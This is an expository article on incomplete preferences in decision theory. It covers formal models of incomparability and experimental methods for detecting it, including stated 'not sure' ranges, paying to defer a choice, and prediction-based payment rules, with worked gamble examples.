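# Detecting Incomparability in People's Preferences: Stated Incomparability and Paying to Postpone a Choice

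## What incomplete preferences are and why ordinary choices do not reveal them

In decision theory and economics, a person's preferences are incomplete when there is at least one pair of options she cannot rank, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. The relation between two such options is called incomparability, and many papers call the person's state indecisiveness. Standard economic theory rules out incomparability by assuming completeness, the axiom that a person can rank any two options (a tie counts as a ranking). Economists who doubt the axiom have had trouble testing it because everyone in an ordinary choice experiment has to pick something, so a person who cannot rank the options looks like a person who can.

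*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) gives the example of a patient choosing between two treatments. One is expected to add 20 years of life at 70 percent quality, and the other 15 years at 90 percent. The patient might well be unable to say which she prefers. She need not think them equally good either, since she would probably still be unable to say if the first treatment added one more month.

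John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms in the 1940s, conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for incomplete preferences. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a parallel theory that does not assume preferences are complete. In a passage that Karni and Vierø quote, Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of all. He thought that other axioms also misdescribe real life, but that completeness is hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

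### The basic relations

Write x ≽ y for weak preference: the person finds x at least as good as y. Any two options then stand in one of these relations:

- Strict preference, x ≻ y: x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not (or the same with x and y swapped).
- Indifference, x ∼ y: both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold.
- Incomparability, x ⋈ y: neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds.

Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both). They are transitive when x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* that economists often define rationality as completeness plus transitivity. The models below drop completeness but keep transitivity.

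Karni and Vierø start from strict preference instead, because it has a clear meaning in choice and weak preference does not. They define a person as indifferent between x and y when exactly the same options are strictly preferred to each. Two options are incomparable when she strictly prefers neither to the other but strictly prefers some third option to only one of them.

That definition provides a test for incomparability, called the small-improvement test. Suppose a person strictly prefers neither x nor y, and x is improved slightly to x⁺, so that x⁺ ≻ x. If she was indifferent between x and y, she must now prefer x⁺ to y. If she does not, she was not indifferent, so x and y are incomparable for her. If she does prefer x⁺ to y, the test shows very little, because a large enough improvement will make x beat y whether she was indifferent or found the two incomparable.

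The test also shows that the relation "strictly prefers neither" need not be transitive. It can hold between x⁺ and y, and between y and x, but not between x⁺ and x. For this reason, some papers call incompleteness "intransitive indifference".

### Several utilities or several probabilities

In ordinary expected utility theory, a person has one utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and one probability for each event. She ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. Because each gamble gets a single number, she can compare any two, so a theory that allows incomparability has to evaluate each gamble in more than one way. The usual rule is unanimity, under which one gamble counts as better than another only if it does better on every evaluation.

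Suppose first that the probabilities are known and the person is unsure of her own tastes, for instance of how much risk she is willing to bear. A set U of utility functions then stands in for the single function u:

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

Here p and q are lotteries (gambles with known probabilities), and E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under u. In this model of imprecise tastes, p and q are incomparable if p has the higher expected utility under some functions in U and q has the higher expected utility under others.

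Nielsen and Rigotti, among others, credit the formula to Aumann, but he proved a weaker result. According to *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), Aumann gave conditions under which a single utility function agrees with the person's strict preferences, meaning that if p ≻ q, then p has the higher expected utility. A higher expected utility does not imply a strict preference, because the function assigns a number to every lottery, including those the person cannot rank. One therefore cannot recover the incomparable pairs from the function. Aumann (1964), a correction published under the same title, fixed one of the original theorems, which was false as stated. The theorem needed either a preference order defined by finitely many linear functions or a stronger version of one of the assumptions.

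The two-way result came four decades later, from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They assume that the set of prizes is compact, such as a closed interval of money amounts, and keep two standard axioms. Independence requires that if p ≽ q, the ranking stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. Continuity requires that if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, the first sequence's limit is at least as good as the second's. A transitive preference satisfies both axioms exactly when some closed, convex set of continuous utility functions represents it in the way the formula describes. The set is unique up to changes that don't affect the ranking. The article's 2002 working paper lists these changes as rescaling the functions,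 shifting them by constants, and adding positive combinations of them. When U contains a single function, the theorem reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Suppose instead that the person knows her tastes but not the odds. This is Bewley's case, in a paper that first circulated in 1986. A set Π of probability estimates takes the place of the single estimate:

x ≻ y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π

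with payoffs measured in utility. This is the model of imprecise beliefs. (Bewley writes it with strict preference and others with weak preference, which matters only at the boundaries.)

The main idea of the proof is geometric. Under Bewley's assumptions, a person prefers x to y exactly when she prefers the difference x − y to getting nothing, and the gambles she prefers to getting nothing form a cone. Each probability estimate in Π corresponds to a flat boundary through zero that keeps the whole cone on one side. If her preferences are complete, the cone fills half of the space, only one such boundary fits, and she has one probability estimate. If the cone is narrower, many boundaries fit. Bewley draws the case of two events as two straight lines that cross at a gamble x. Gambles above both lines are better than x, gambles below both are worse, and those in the two wedges between the lines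 are the ones she cannot compare with x.

Incompleteness comes from requiring every probability estimate to favor a gamble before preferring it, not merely from having many estimates. In a rival model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person also has many estimates but judges each gamble by its lowest expected value among them. This gives each gamble a single number, so the ranking is complete.

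Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, put the two sources together:

p ≽ q if and only if E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every u in U and every π in Π

With one utility function this becomes Bewley's model, and with one probability estimate it becomes the model of imprecise tastes. Nielsen and Rigotti illustrate the difference with insurance. A buyer may be unable to compare two policies because she does not know how likely she is to fall ill, or because she does not know how much risk she can stand. Information about illness rates would help her only in the first case. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) makes the same distinction between "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes".

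### Two gambles

Two gambles from Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment illustrate this. Gamble A pays $11 if an event occurs and $9 if it does not. Gamble B pays $2 if the event occurs and $14 if it does not. Let π be the probability of the event, and assume utility is linear, so that only expected dollars matter. A is worth 9 + 2π and B is worth 14 − 12π, so they are equal at π = 5/14, or about 0.36. B is better when π is below that value, and A is better when π is above it.

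Now take a person whose estimates of π range from 0.3 to 0.5.

| Expected value | at π = 0.3 | at π = 5/14 | at π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9.60 | $9.71 | $10.00 |
| B | $10.40 | $9.71 | $8.00 |
| A with $0.50 added to both payoffs | $10.10 | $10.21 | $10.50 |

The ranking of A and B reverses within her range for π, so they are incomparable for her. Adding $0.50 to both payoffs of A does not make the gambles comparable, because at π = 0.3 the improved A is still worth less than B. Someone certain that π is 5/14 would be indifferent between the original gambles, so the extra $0.50 would lead that person to choose A.

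Gamble A beats B at every estimate only if both of A's payoffs rise by more than $0.80, and B beats A at every estimate only if both of A's payoffs fall by more than $2. Between those points the person cannot rank the two gambles. For an indifferent person, the interval is a single point. Karni and Vierø propose a measure of this kind, the width of the range of sure amounts that a person cannot compare with a bet. For B that range runs from $8 to $10.40. Its width, $2.40, is the spread of her beliefs (0.2) times the difference between the two prizes ($12).

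Imprecise tastes can have the same effect even when the odds are known. If π is one third, B has the higher expected value, $10 against $9.67. But under logarithmic utility, where each extra dollar counts for less the more one already has, A is as good as a sure $9.62 and B only as good as a sure $7.32. A person who is drawn to both ways of valuing money cannot rank the two gambles.

### What a forced choice leaves out

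If a person's preferences are complete, her choices reveal them. Apart from ties, which have long been difficult to detect, she weakly prefers x to y if and only if she chooses x when offered the two. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains that this fails when preferences are incomplete, because a person who cannot rank x and y must still take one of them, and a person with complete preferences could have made the same choice.

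Three people can choose A over B for different reasons. The first is sure that π is 0.4, so she values A at $9.80 and B at $9.20 and prefers A. The second has estimates of π from 0.3 to 0.5 and follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule. She compares the gambles' lowest values, $9.60 for A and $8 for B, and also prefers A. The third has the same range of estimates but insists on unanimity among them, so she cannot rank the gambles. When she has to choose, she uses 0.4, the middle of her range, and takes A.

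As long as she falls back on 0.4, every forced choice she makes, over any gambles, matches the choice of the woman who is sure of 0.4. We therefore can't distinguish the two women by collecting more forced choices or by designing better gambles.

The small-improvement test does not help either if the experimenter has to run it through forced choices. The test starts from a person who strictly prefers neither option, and a forced choice cannot establish that. Bewley considers a person who has chosen x over y and is then offered a small bribe to switch. If she refuses, she seems to prefer x; if she accepts, she seems to have been close to indifferent. He concludes that incomparability looks like an empty category when judged by choices alone. The woman who falls back on 0.4 will keep A when B comes with an extra $0.50 and switch to B when it comes with an extra $0.70, just as if she mildly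 preferred A.

Small sums of money do help distinguish indifference from strict preference. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested testing whether someone was indifferent when they picked x by adding tiny amounts to the options and seeing whether the choice changes. *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (Danan, 2006) made this suggestion precise. Under assumptions that include continuity, the method recovers preferences even though no single choice shows whether the person was indifferent. Applied to the woman in the example, it would lead us to conclude that she strictly prefers A.

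Some people follow no fixed rule when they cannot rank their options, and their choices do leave evidence of incomparability. Someone who picks haphazardly between options she cannot rank may take A over B today and B over an improved A tomorrow, which no complete and transitive ranking allows. But carelessness or a change of mind could produce the same choices. As Nielsen and Rigotti note, inferring incomparability from such reversals requires a model of how people complete their preferences when they have to. Bewley's own model would remove much of this evidence, because it assumes inertia, meaning that a person stays with what she has unless an alternative is strictly better. He introduces this assumption partly because it keeps her from making costly cycles of choices. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, written with Daniel Cajueiro, Ribeiro (2025) shows that checking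 whether choices fit an incomplete preference is also computationally hard when researchers cannot control which menus people choose from.

### Paying for answers

Experimenters attach money to decisions so that participants take them seriously. A payment rule is incentive compatible when a truthful answer is the person's best answer. This is easy to achieve with a single paid decision but not with many, because participants may treat their answers as a package. In an example from Ohio State University, a person chooses repeatedly between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. Someone who dislikes risk might choose the stock every time, since a portfolio of many stocks can be fairly safe.

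The usual remedy is to draw one decision at random at the end and pay only for that one, so that no two answers pay out together. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, proved that this is essentially the only incentive-compatible rule if the only assumption about people is statewise monotonicity. This means that a person prefers one set of possible payments to another if she likes what she gets at least as much whichever decision is drawn, and more for at least one. Whether people behave this way is an empirical question. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, had 1,003 online participants make a choice under random payment and then repeat a choice that, for some of them, was the only one that counted. Random payment changed the answers in two of the four decisions they tested, and the earlier studies they review have mixed results.

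Even a perfect rule of this type only gets people to pick their favourite. A person facing incomparable options has no favourite, so either pick is equally truthful. To observe incomparability, the experimenter has to offer another answer, and it is hard to decide what that answer should pay. For example, if a coin flip determines the payment of everyone who says they cannot choose, people who like to leave things to chance will say this too.

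Economists have found two ways around this problem. One is to let people say that they cannot rank the options, with payments designed so that undecided people lose nothing by saying so and decided people have no incentive to say it. The other is to let people postpone the choice. Danan proposed this method on the assumption that a person strictly prefers to postpone a choice exactly when she cannot rank the options. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, turned the proposal into an experiment in which postponing carries a small cost. The cost is needed because someone who is indifferent between two options may be happy to wait for free but has no reason to pay to wait.

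## Letting people answer "I don't know" or "I am not sure"

The simplest way to observe incomparability is to offer it as an answer. A participant sees two options, x and y, and marks one of four replies: she prefers x, she prefers y, she finds them equally good, or she doesn't know which she prefers. The experimenter reads the first two as strict preference, the third as indifference and the fourth as incomparability. If the experimenter draws this question for payment, a participant who marked x gets x, and one who found the options equally good won't mind which she gets. An "I don't know" doesn't determine which option the participant should get, so the experimenter needs a separate payment rule for it.

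Experimenters have offered participants different sets of replies. Cohen, Jaffray and Said (1987), in *Experimental comparison of individual behavior under risk and under uncertainty*, let participants declare either definite indifference or uncertainty. Butler and Loomes (2007) let participants say, about either of two lotteries, that they definitely preferred it or that they thought they preferred it but weren't sure. Other experimenters offer a single "not sure" and leave out indifference, an omission that does little harm with the right set of questions.

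### Unsure ranges in a list of sure amounts

In many of these experiments, people are given a list and choose in each row between the same lottery and a sure amount of money, which rises from row to row. Someone who knows her preferences chooses the lottery in the early rows and the money in the later ones. The amount at which she switches is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she values as much as the lottery.

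Cohen and colleagues used lists of this kind mainly to find certainty equivalents. According to Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer's *On preference imprecision* (2015), they pooled any rows where a participant was indifferent or uncertain and used the midpoint as her certainty equivalent. They analysed the midpoints rather than the ranges, which interested later researchers. In the 1990s, Dubourg and co-authors presented prices one at a time on rotating discs and asked people whether they were sure they would trade. Hanley and co-authors (2009) had an interviewer read out rising sums to find what a respondent "would definitely pay" for an environmental improvement, then falling sums to find what she definitely would not pay. The two series did not have to meet.

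Cubitt and colleagues put the whole list on one sheet. For a lottery with a 60 percent chance of £35 and a 40 percent chance of £17, the list ran from £17 to £35 in steps of 50 pence. Participants drew one line down the rows where they were sure they preferred the lottery and another down the rows where they were sure they preferred the money. If any rows remained, they drew a third line through them in a column headed "I'm not sure about my preference". They then marked a switching point, where they wanted to change from lottery to money if they had to. In the worked example, a person is sure of the lottery up to £23 and sure of the money from £27. She is unsure from £23.50 to £26.50, a range £3 wide, and she switches just after £24.

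Such a list amounts to a small-improvement test with steps of 50 pence, so indifference can account for at most one unsure row. A run of several needs some other explanation. (The same reasoning makes it odd for anyone to report "definite indifference" over a range of sums, as participants in the 1987 experiment could.)

The experiment took place at the University of Nottingham with 82 participants, and Cubitt and colleagues analysed data from 79 of them. They divided 33 lotteries between two groups, and each person filled in 20 or 27 sheets, including repeats. On average, 87 percent of participants reported an unsure range for a lottery, and the share varied from 61 to 100 percent across lotteries. Everyone in one group was unsure at least once, but at least one person in the other group never was. A person's average unsure range across all their sheets was typically a little over £4 wide,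 but these averages ran from zero to more than £9. Cubitt and colleagues found no link between the unsure range and gender or caution about risk.

A list with 50-pence steps passes through the amounts that are hardest to compare with the lottery, so even a person with a very narrow range of doubt will probably encounter an amount within it. The 87 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how often people face options they can't rank. The width of the range is more informative. For the lottery in the example, whose expected value is £27.80, the average switching point was £24.76 and the range was £3.73 wide on average.

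Participants marked their own switching points, so these can also be compared with the midpoints that were used in earlier practice. The two averages differed significantly for 11 of the 33 lotteries, and in 10 of those people switched below the middle of the range. For example, with a 5 percent chance of £22.50, the average midpoint was £5.30 and the average switching point was £4.44. Taking the midpoint is therefore a rule that the researcher imposes. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) makes the general point about measures of well-being that when incomplete preferences yield an interval, any procedure for turning it into a complete ranking involves a normative choice.

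### Options that are each better on a different attribute

Money lotteries are unusual because they can be described entirely in pounds and percentages. In many everyday comparisons, each option is better on a different attribute. For example, one flat might cost €600 a month and be 20 minutes from work, while another costs €640 and is 15 minutes away. If one flat instead cost €450 and was 45 minutes away, and the other cost €850 and was 5 minutes away, the trade-off would have the same form, but each flat's advantage would be much bigger. Researchers call the size of these opposing advantages the "attribute spread", and they call the clash between the attributes "conflict".

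The spread can be unrelated to how close the flats are in overall value. A person with complete preferences could find the two flats in each pair equally good. Each pair would then lie on one indifference curve, a line joining all the combinations of rent and distance that she likes equally. The second pair would be further apart along its curve.

Deparis, Mousseau and Oztürk (2010), in *Analyse expérimentale du comportement décisionnel*, set out a design that separates spread from closeness in value. The participants were third-year students at the École Centrale Paris who needed flats for their final internships. In a first series of choices between flats, they could pick one or say they were indifferent. The choices appeared unrelated, but they converged step by step on pairs that each person found equally good, tracing out three indifference curves per person. A second series varied the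 spread between the flats and the distance between their curves, and half of the participants could also declare two flats incomparable. The researchers predicted that this answer would become more common as the spread grew, and less common as the curves moved apart and one flat became clearly better.

*When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences* (Deparis, Mousseau and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which participants compared pairs of options with varying degrees of conflict. When participants could say that two options were incomparable, they did so more often as the conflict increased. When they could only state a preference or indifference, greater conflict led them to say more often that the options were equally good.

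The second effect is more surprising. It probably arose because people who could not rank the options chose "equally good" as the closest answer available. If people had used "equally good" in its theoretical sense, a larger spread would have given them no reason to choose it more often. We would even expect them to choose it less often, since rough judgments of two very different flats should rarely come out exactly equal. The spread changed people's answers even when they had no way to express incomparability, so offering an "incomparable" answer does not create the difficulty in ranking. In experiments that offer indifference but no "I don't know", some of the reported indifference is probably incomparability, especially between very different options.

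This matters for methods that rely on people being able to say when two options are equally good. *The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences* (Deparis, Mousseau and colleagues, 2015) studies one such method, called matching. The researcher describes two flats but leaves out the rent of the second, and asks what rent would make them equally good. Suppose the first flat costs €600 and is 20 minutes away, the second is 10 minutes away, and the person answers €680. In a reverse matching, the researcher sets the second flat's rent at €680, erases the €600 from the first, and asks again. If the person's preferences are complete, the answer has to be €600. But if she can't rank the flats when the second's rent is anywhere between €640 and €720, then €680 was only one of many figures she could have named, and she has no particular reason to come back to €600.

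### What to pay after an "I don't know"

If the experimenter draws a question that the participant answered with "I don't know", the participant must still receive something, and every obvious way of deciding what to give her creates a problem.

If a participant gets nothing for answering "I don't know", she would do better to pick an option at random, and after reading the instructions she will. If she gets a fixed sum, say £10, then people who prefer £10 to both options will say "I don't know" even if they clearly rank the two. If the experimenter chooses for her, the answer will appeal to people who trust the experimenter's judgment or don't want to be responsible for a bad result, but it will put off those who suspect the experimenter will hand over whichever option is cheaper.

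A coin flip may be less neutral than it looks, because flipping a coin between a lottery and a sure sum creates a two-stage lottery. As Cubitt and colleagues point out, people may like or dislike two-stage lotteries for their own sake.

Nielsen and Rigotti add that the problem is worse when the odds are unknown, because a coin flip can replace them with known odds. Suppose bet X pays $10 if some event occurs and bet Y pays $10 if it does not. Someone whose estimates of the event's probability run from 0.4 to 0.6, and who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule, values each bet at $4. A coin flip between the bets gives her a 50 percent chance of $10 whether or not the event occurs, so she values it at $5. Her preferences are complete, and she is indifferent between X and Y. Yet if "I don't know" leads to a coin flip, she will say it, because she strictly prefers the flip to either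 bet.

Cubitt and colleagues avoid these problems by using the participant's switching point to settle the payment when she is unsure, so no other person or coin decides for her. They draw one sheet and one row at random. If she was sure in that row, she gets what she said she preferred. If she was unsure, she gets the lottery when the row comes before her switching point and the money when it comes after. The drawback, as Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, is that any other unsure range containing the same switching point earns the same reward.

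For example, suppose a person given a shortened list for the same lottery is unsure from £24 to £26 and would switch between £24 and £25 if she had to choose. She could fill in the sheet accurately, claim to be sure everywhere, or claim to be unsure everywhere.

| Sure amount | Accurate sheet | "Sure everywhere" | "Unsure everywhere" | What she gets on any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £22 | lottery | lottery | not sure | the lottery |
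| £23 | lottery | lottery | not sure | the lottery |
| £24 | not sure | lottery | not sure | the lottery |
| £25 | not sure | money | not sure | £25 |
| £26 | not sure | money | not sure | £26 |
| £27 | money | money | not sure | £27 |

The last column depends only on where she switches. She neither gains nor loses by reporting her range accurately, so even weak motives could decide what she writes. Some people might report too narrow a range to avoid drawing an extra line or looking indecisive. Others might report too wide a range because they want to use a column that the experimenter provided.

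The payment rule gives a person with complete preferences a reason to choose her switching point carefully. If the lottery is worth £24 to her and she switches at £26, she risks getting the lottery in a row where she would rather have had £25. But for a person who can't rank the lottery against any amount from £24 to £26, no switching point in that range is better than another. Cubitt and colleagues treat her switching point as her best estimate of what the lottery is worth to her, but it could equally be arbitrary.

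In 2015 they saw no obvious way to reward people for revealing imprecision, so they thought that measuring it directly would always depend on self-reports. Nielsen and Rigotti have since paid participants according to a prediction based on the questions they did answer, and Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, propose an incentive-compatible mechanism in which certain choices reveal that a person cannot rank the alternatives.

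### Whether unrewarded answers are worth anything

Cubitt and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a participant who guesses the experiment is about imprecision might report a little of it on either side of a perfectly precise preference, because she loses nothing by doing so. We would then learn little from her answer about what she does when more is at stake.

Cubitt and colleagues reply that researchers have to test whether unpaid answers measure anything, and that the lack of payment does not settle the question. Economists who study happiness already use unpaid answers, and paying participants does not stop them from trying to please the experimenter. Cubitt and colleagues therefore checked whether the unsure ranges vary sensibly from lottery to lottery, stay the same on repetition, and predict behavior that is paid.

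The ranges vary in an orderly way. In one series of lotteries, the probabilities and the expected value stayed fixed while the prizes moved apart, from £18 and £14 to £30 and £6. The average unsure range grew from £1.00 to £6.55, staying between 25 and 27 percent of the gap between the prizes. Butler and Loomes had found ranges of 21 to 28 percent with different procedures. When both prizes fell by the same amount, keeping the gap at £18, the width of the range changed little.

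This regularity is weaker evidence than it looks. Each list ran from the lower prize to the higher one, so a wider gap between the prizes meant more rows, with 9 for the £18 and £14 lottery and 49 for the £30 and £6 one. A participant with no real doubts who marked about a quarter of every list as unsure would produce the same pattern.

Comparisons that hold the list fixed avoid this objection. Two lotteries offered either £22.50 or nothing, and both used a list running from £0 to £22.50. The average unsure range was £5.40 when the chance of winning was 75 percent and £2.80 when it was 99 percent. The range generally narrowed as a lottery came closer to a certain outcome, whether a win or a loss. Distance from certainty accounted for about three quarters of the differences between lotteries in the width of the range, measured as a share of the gap between the prizes. Participants who filled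 in a quarter of each list out of politeness would not produce this result. However, an unsure range of £2.80 for a lottery that pays out 99 times in 100 suggests that some participants marked more doubt than they had.

The ranges hardly changed when people repeated the task. Participants saw 14 of the lotteries twice, with other tasks in between. The average range widened for seven of them and narrowed for the other seven, and only one change was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that people are unsure only because the task is new to them. It also answers the worry that having to name a switching point might lead people to make up their minds, since the ranges should then have been narrower the second time. But the ranges could also have stayed the same because people had a stable habit of filling in the sheets, rather than stable preferences.

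The best evidence comes from the switching points, because those were paid. When participants valued a lottery a second time, their switching points moved more for the lotteries with wider unsure ranges. The average width explained 82 percent of the variation between lotteries in this movement. For individual answers, after allowing for the prizes and probabilities, each extra pound of unsure range went with a further 11 pence of movement, a small but statistically significant effect. The unpaid answers thus carried some information about the paid ones, which they would not have done if people had drawn the third line only to oblige.

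The ranges were less successful at explaining why people violate expected utility theory. Butler and Loomes had conjectured that imprecision might explain several well-known violations, including the common ratio effect. By their own valuations, 79 percent of the Nottingham participants ranked a sure £22.50 above an 80 percent chance of £30. When Cubitt and colleagues cut both chances of winning to a quarter of their original values, only 31 percent ranked the safer lottery higher. Under expected utility theory, this change should not affect anyone's ranking. If imprecision were the cause, the people whose rankings changed should have been those with wide unsure ranges. Cubitt and colleagues tested for this link in eight comparisons of neighboring lottery pairs, four for this effect and four for a related one, and found a significant link in only one.

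That result limits how much of people's odd behavior imprecision can explain. The ranges can still be meaningful, because a person can be unsure of her preferences without breaking this particular rule, or break it while being quite sure. Butler and Loomes also found that the pattern of imprecision depends on whether people answer in money or in probabilities, so the width of a range depends on the response scale as well as the lottery.

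Unrewarded answers therefore measure something, but it may not be incomparability. Cubitt and colleagues describe two states of mind that could lead someone to answer "I'm not sure". In the first, a person knows that her choices vary, and marks the rows where she might choose differently on another occasion. She could have a complete ranking at every moment, but one that changes from day to day. In the second, she lacks sufficient reasons to settle on either option, much as someone who knows little about French politics may be unsure who the president of France is. Only the second comes close to incomparability in the sense of Aumann or Bewley, but both could produce wide ranges and unstable switching points. To tell them apart, Cubitt and colleagues suggest asking people how much they expect their own choices to vary, which they did not ask their participants.

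## Paying people according to a prediction of their preferences

If a participant says she can't rank two gambles, it is hard to pay her fairly with one of them. Nielsen and Rigotti avoid the problem by never paying anyone directly for a question that allows this answer. They use her other answers, leaving out any "I don't know", to estimate what kinds of gamble she likes, and they pay her according to what the estimate implies about different gambles.

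Economists had already used predictions to reward people for answers about hypothetical options. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) asked employers to rate résumés that the employers knew were invented. They then used the ratings to match each employer with real students graduating from the University of Pennsylvania, so employers who wanted good matches had a reason to rate carefully. Nielsen and Rigotti adapted this idea to let people also say they didn't know.

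### The gambles and the four answers

Every gamble in the main experiment depended on whether Merriam-Webster's online "word of the day" would be a verb three days later. The experimenters did not control the word, so participants had little reason to suspect them of rigging it. The experimenters also gave participants a list of 30 words, ten of them verbs. They wanted an event about which people would hold varied and uncertain beliefs. For many other events, such as whether a distant city will be warmer than some temperature, people assume the chance is fifty-fifty.

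Each participant compared 25 gambles with each of the two gambles described earlier, A ($9 without a verb, $11 with one) and B ($14 without a verb, $2 with one). The 25 included A and B, so participants also compared each of these with itself. Nielsen and Rigotti chose the others mainly because they would be hard to rank against A or B for someone who thought the chance of a verb was about one in three. They added some that most people would find easy to rank, including a few that paid more or less than A or B whatever the word was.

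In the free-choice round, participants could rank either gamble above the other, say "I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same", or say "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". In the forced-choice round, they had to rank one gamble above the other. The instructions told those who were indifferent or undecided to pick the answer they thought fitted best. Everyone took both rounds, in random order, making 100 comparisons in total per person. Participants also estimated how likely a verb was and said whether they were sure of that estimate. Those who were unsure could give a range.

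The 639 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, an online platform. They earned $5 for about 35 minutes of work, and one in ten won a bonus that averaged $12.10. The bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision. If the decision came from the forced-choice round, the participant received the gamble she had chosen. If it was her stated belief, she received a bet worth $5 under a standard rule for eliciting beliefs. If it came from the free-choice round, the researchers paid her according to their prediction of her preferences.

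### Two ways of turning answers into a payment

Participants read only a short explanation that the researchers would work out from their answers which gambles they liked, pick two gambles, and pay them the one they seemed to prefer. They could click a button for more detail, and 27 percent did.

This explanation covered two different procedures. For the first 501 participants, Nielsen and Rigotti built a "better-than" set and a "worse-than" set, each starting with ten random gambles with payoffs between $0 and $20. If a participant said she preferred a gamble to B, they replaced one gamble in the better set with an improved version of the one she preferred, usually one that paid $1 more whatever the word was. If she said she preferred B, they put a slightly worse version of the other gamble into the worse set. They changed both sets if she called the gambles exactly the same, and neither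 if she said "I don't know". To pay her, they picked one of the two sets with equal chances. If it was the better set, she received a random gamble from it, and if it was the worse set, she received B.

This procedure assumes nothing about the shape of anyone's utility function, and it never has to settle a comparison that the participant could not make. Its weakness is that her answers change which gambles she can win. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that a participant who thought the starting gambles were very good would not want to replace them, though they add that this belief would be mistaken because the starting gambles were random.

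However, a person with accurate beliefs could have the same reason to hide a preference. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of a verb and cares only about expected dollars. A gamble that pays $7 without a verb and $10 with one is worth $8.50 to her, and B is worth $8. If she says she prefers the first gamble, a gamble worth $9.50 enters the better set. If it replaces one of the original random gambles, which are worth $10 on average, she would have done better to say "I don't know". She loses only two and a half cents on average, because the researchers use the better set half the time and then draw one of its ten gambles, but she gains nothing from the truthful answer to offset that loss. A truthful "I prefer B" also earns her nothing, as Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge, because she receives B from the worse set whatever that set contains.

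They therefore paid the last 138 participants differently. They took each person's answers, except "I don't know", and fitted a standard utility function with a single unknown number, her aversion to risk, choosing the value that made her answers most probable. They then used the fitted function to predict whether she would prefer B or a gamble that paid $9 without a verb and $5 with one, a comparison that no participant had seen, and paid her with the option they predicted she would prefer. A careless answer could distort the estimate, so a person who was unsure had a reason to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

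This second procedure assumes that everyone can rank the two gambles used for payment, which is odd in an experiment about people who may not be able to. It also assumes a particular form of utility function, and a person whose tastes do not fit that form might gain by misreporting them. The incentive to answer carefully is also weak, because an answer affects a person's payment only if it moves the estimate of her risk aversion across the point where the prediction switches from B to the safer gamble. For someone who thinks a verb has one chance in three, that point is roughly the risk aversion implied by logarithmic utility. A person whose true risk aversion is near the switching point would be almost equally happy with either gamble.

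### How often people said they did not know

In the free-choice round, 252 of the 639 participants (39 percent) said "I don't know" at least once. They gave this answer an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons, and nobody gave it more than 17 times. If we exclude comparisons of a gamble with itself, "I don't know" made up 2.1 percent of the answers about A and 3.3 percent of those about B. Participants called the two gambles exactly the same in 4.5 percent of the comparisons with A and 4.5 percent of those with B. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that many people have incomplete preferences, but that each finds only a few of these pairs incomparable.

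People counted among the 39 percent if they answered "I don't know" at least once in 50 comparisons. If everyone had clicked that answer by accident once in every 100 comparisons, about 39 percent of people would also have given it at least once, but those people would have given it only about 1.3 times each on average. The actual average was 3.3 times, so the answers were more concentrated in certain people than they would be if accidents were spread evenly over everyone. One participant gave the answer 14 times.

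Women were more likely than men to say "I don't know". Age, education, socioeconomic status and investing experience made no significant difference among the 302 participants with complete data. The gender difference may not be general, since Cubitt and colleagues found no link between gender and the width of people's unsure ranges.

A low rate of "I don't know" could also mean that people are reluctant to give that answer. To test this, Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 200 more people and hid some of the payoffs behind symbols. Each symbol always stood for the same unknown sum between $0 and $20. In the two complicated comparisons, some payoffs were formulas such as 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1).

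| Comparison (payoff without a verb, payoff with one) | Strict preference | Exactly the same | I don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, x) and ($14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, x) and ($14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| First complicated pair | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second complicated pair | 39% | 11% | 51% |

In this version, 76 percent of people said "I don't know" at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti infer that at least three quarters of people are willing to give this answer, and that many of those who never gave it in the main experiment therefore had no need to.

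The inference is reasonable, but the 76 percent does not measure incomparability, because most of these people did not know what a gamble pays and may know exactly how they would rank it once they found out. The third row comes closest to the theory. Nothing distinguishes x from y, so a person with complete preferences would have good reason to be indifferent, as half of the participants were. A person who considers many possible values of x and y, and ranks one gamble above the other only if it is better under all of them, cannot rank the pair, and 36 percent of participants said they couldn't.

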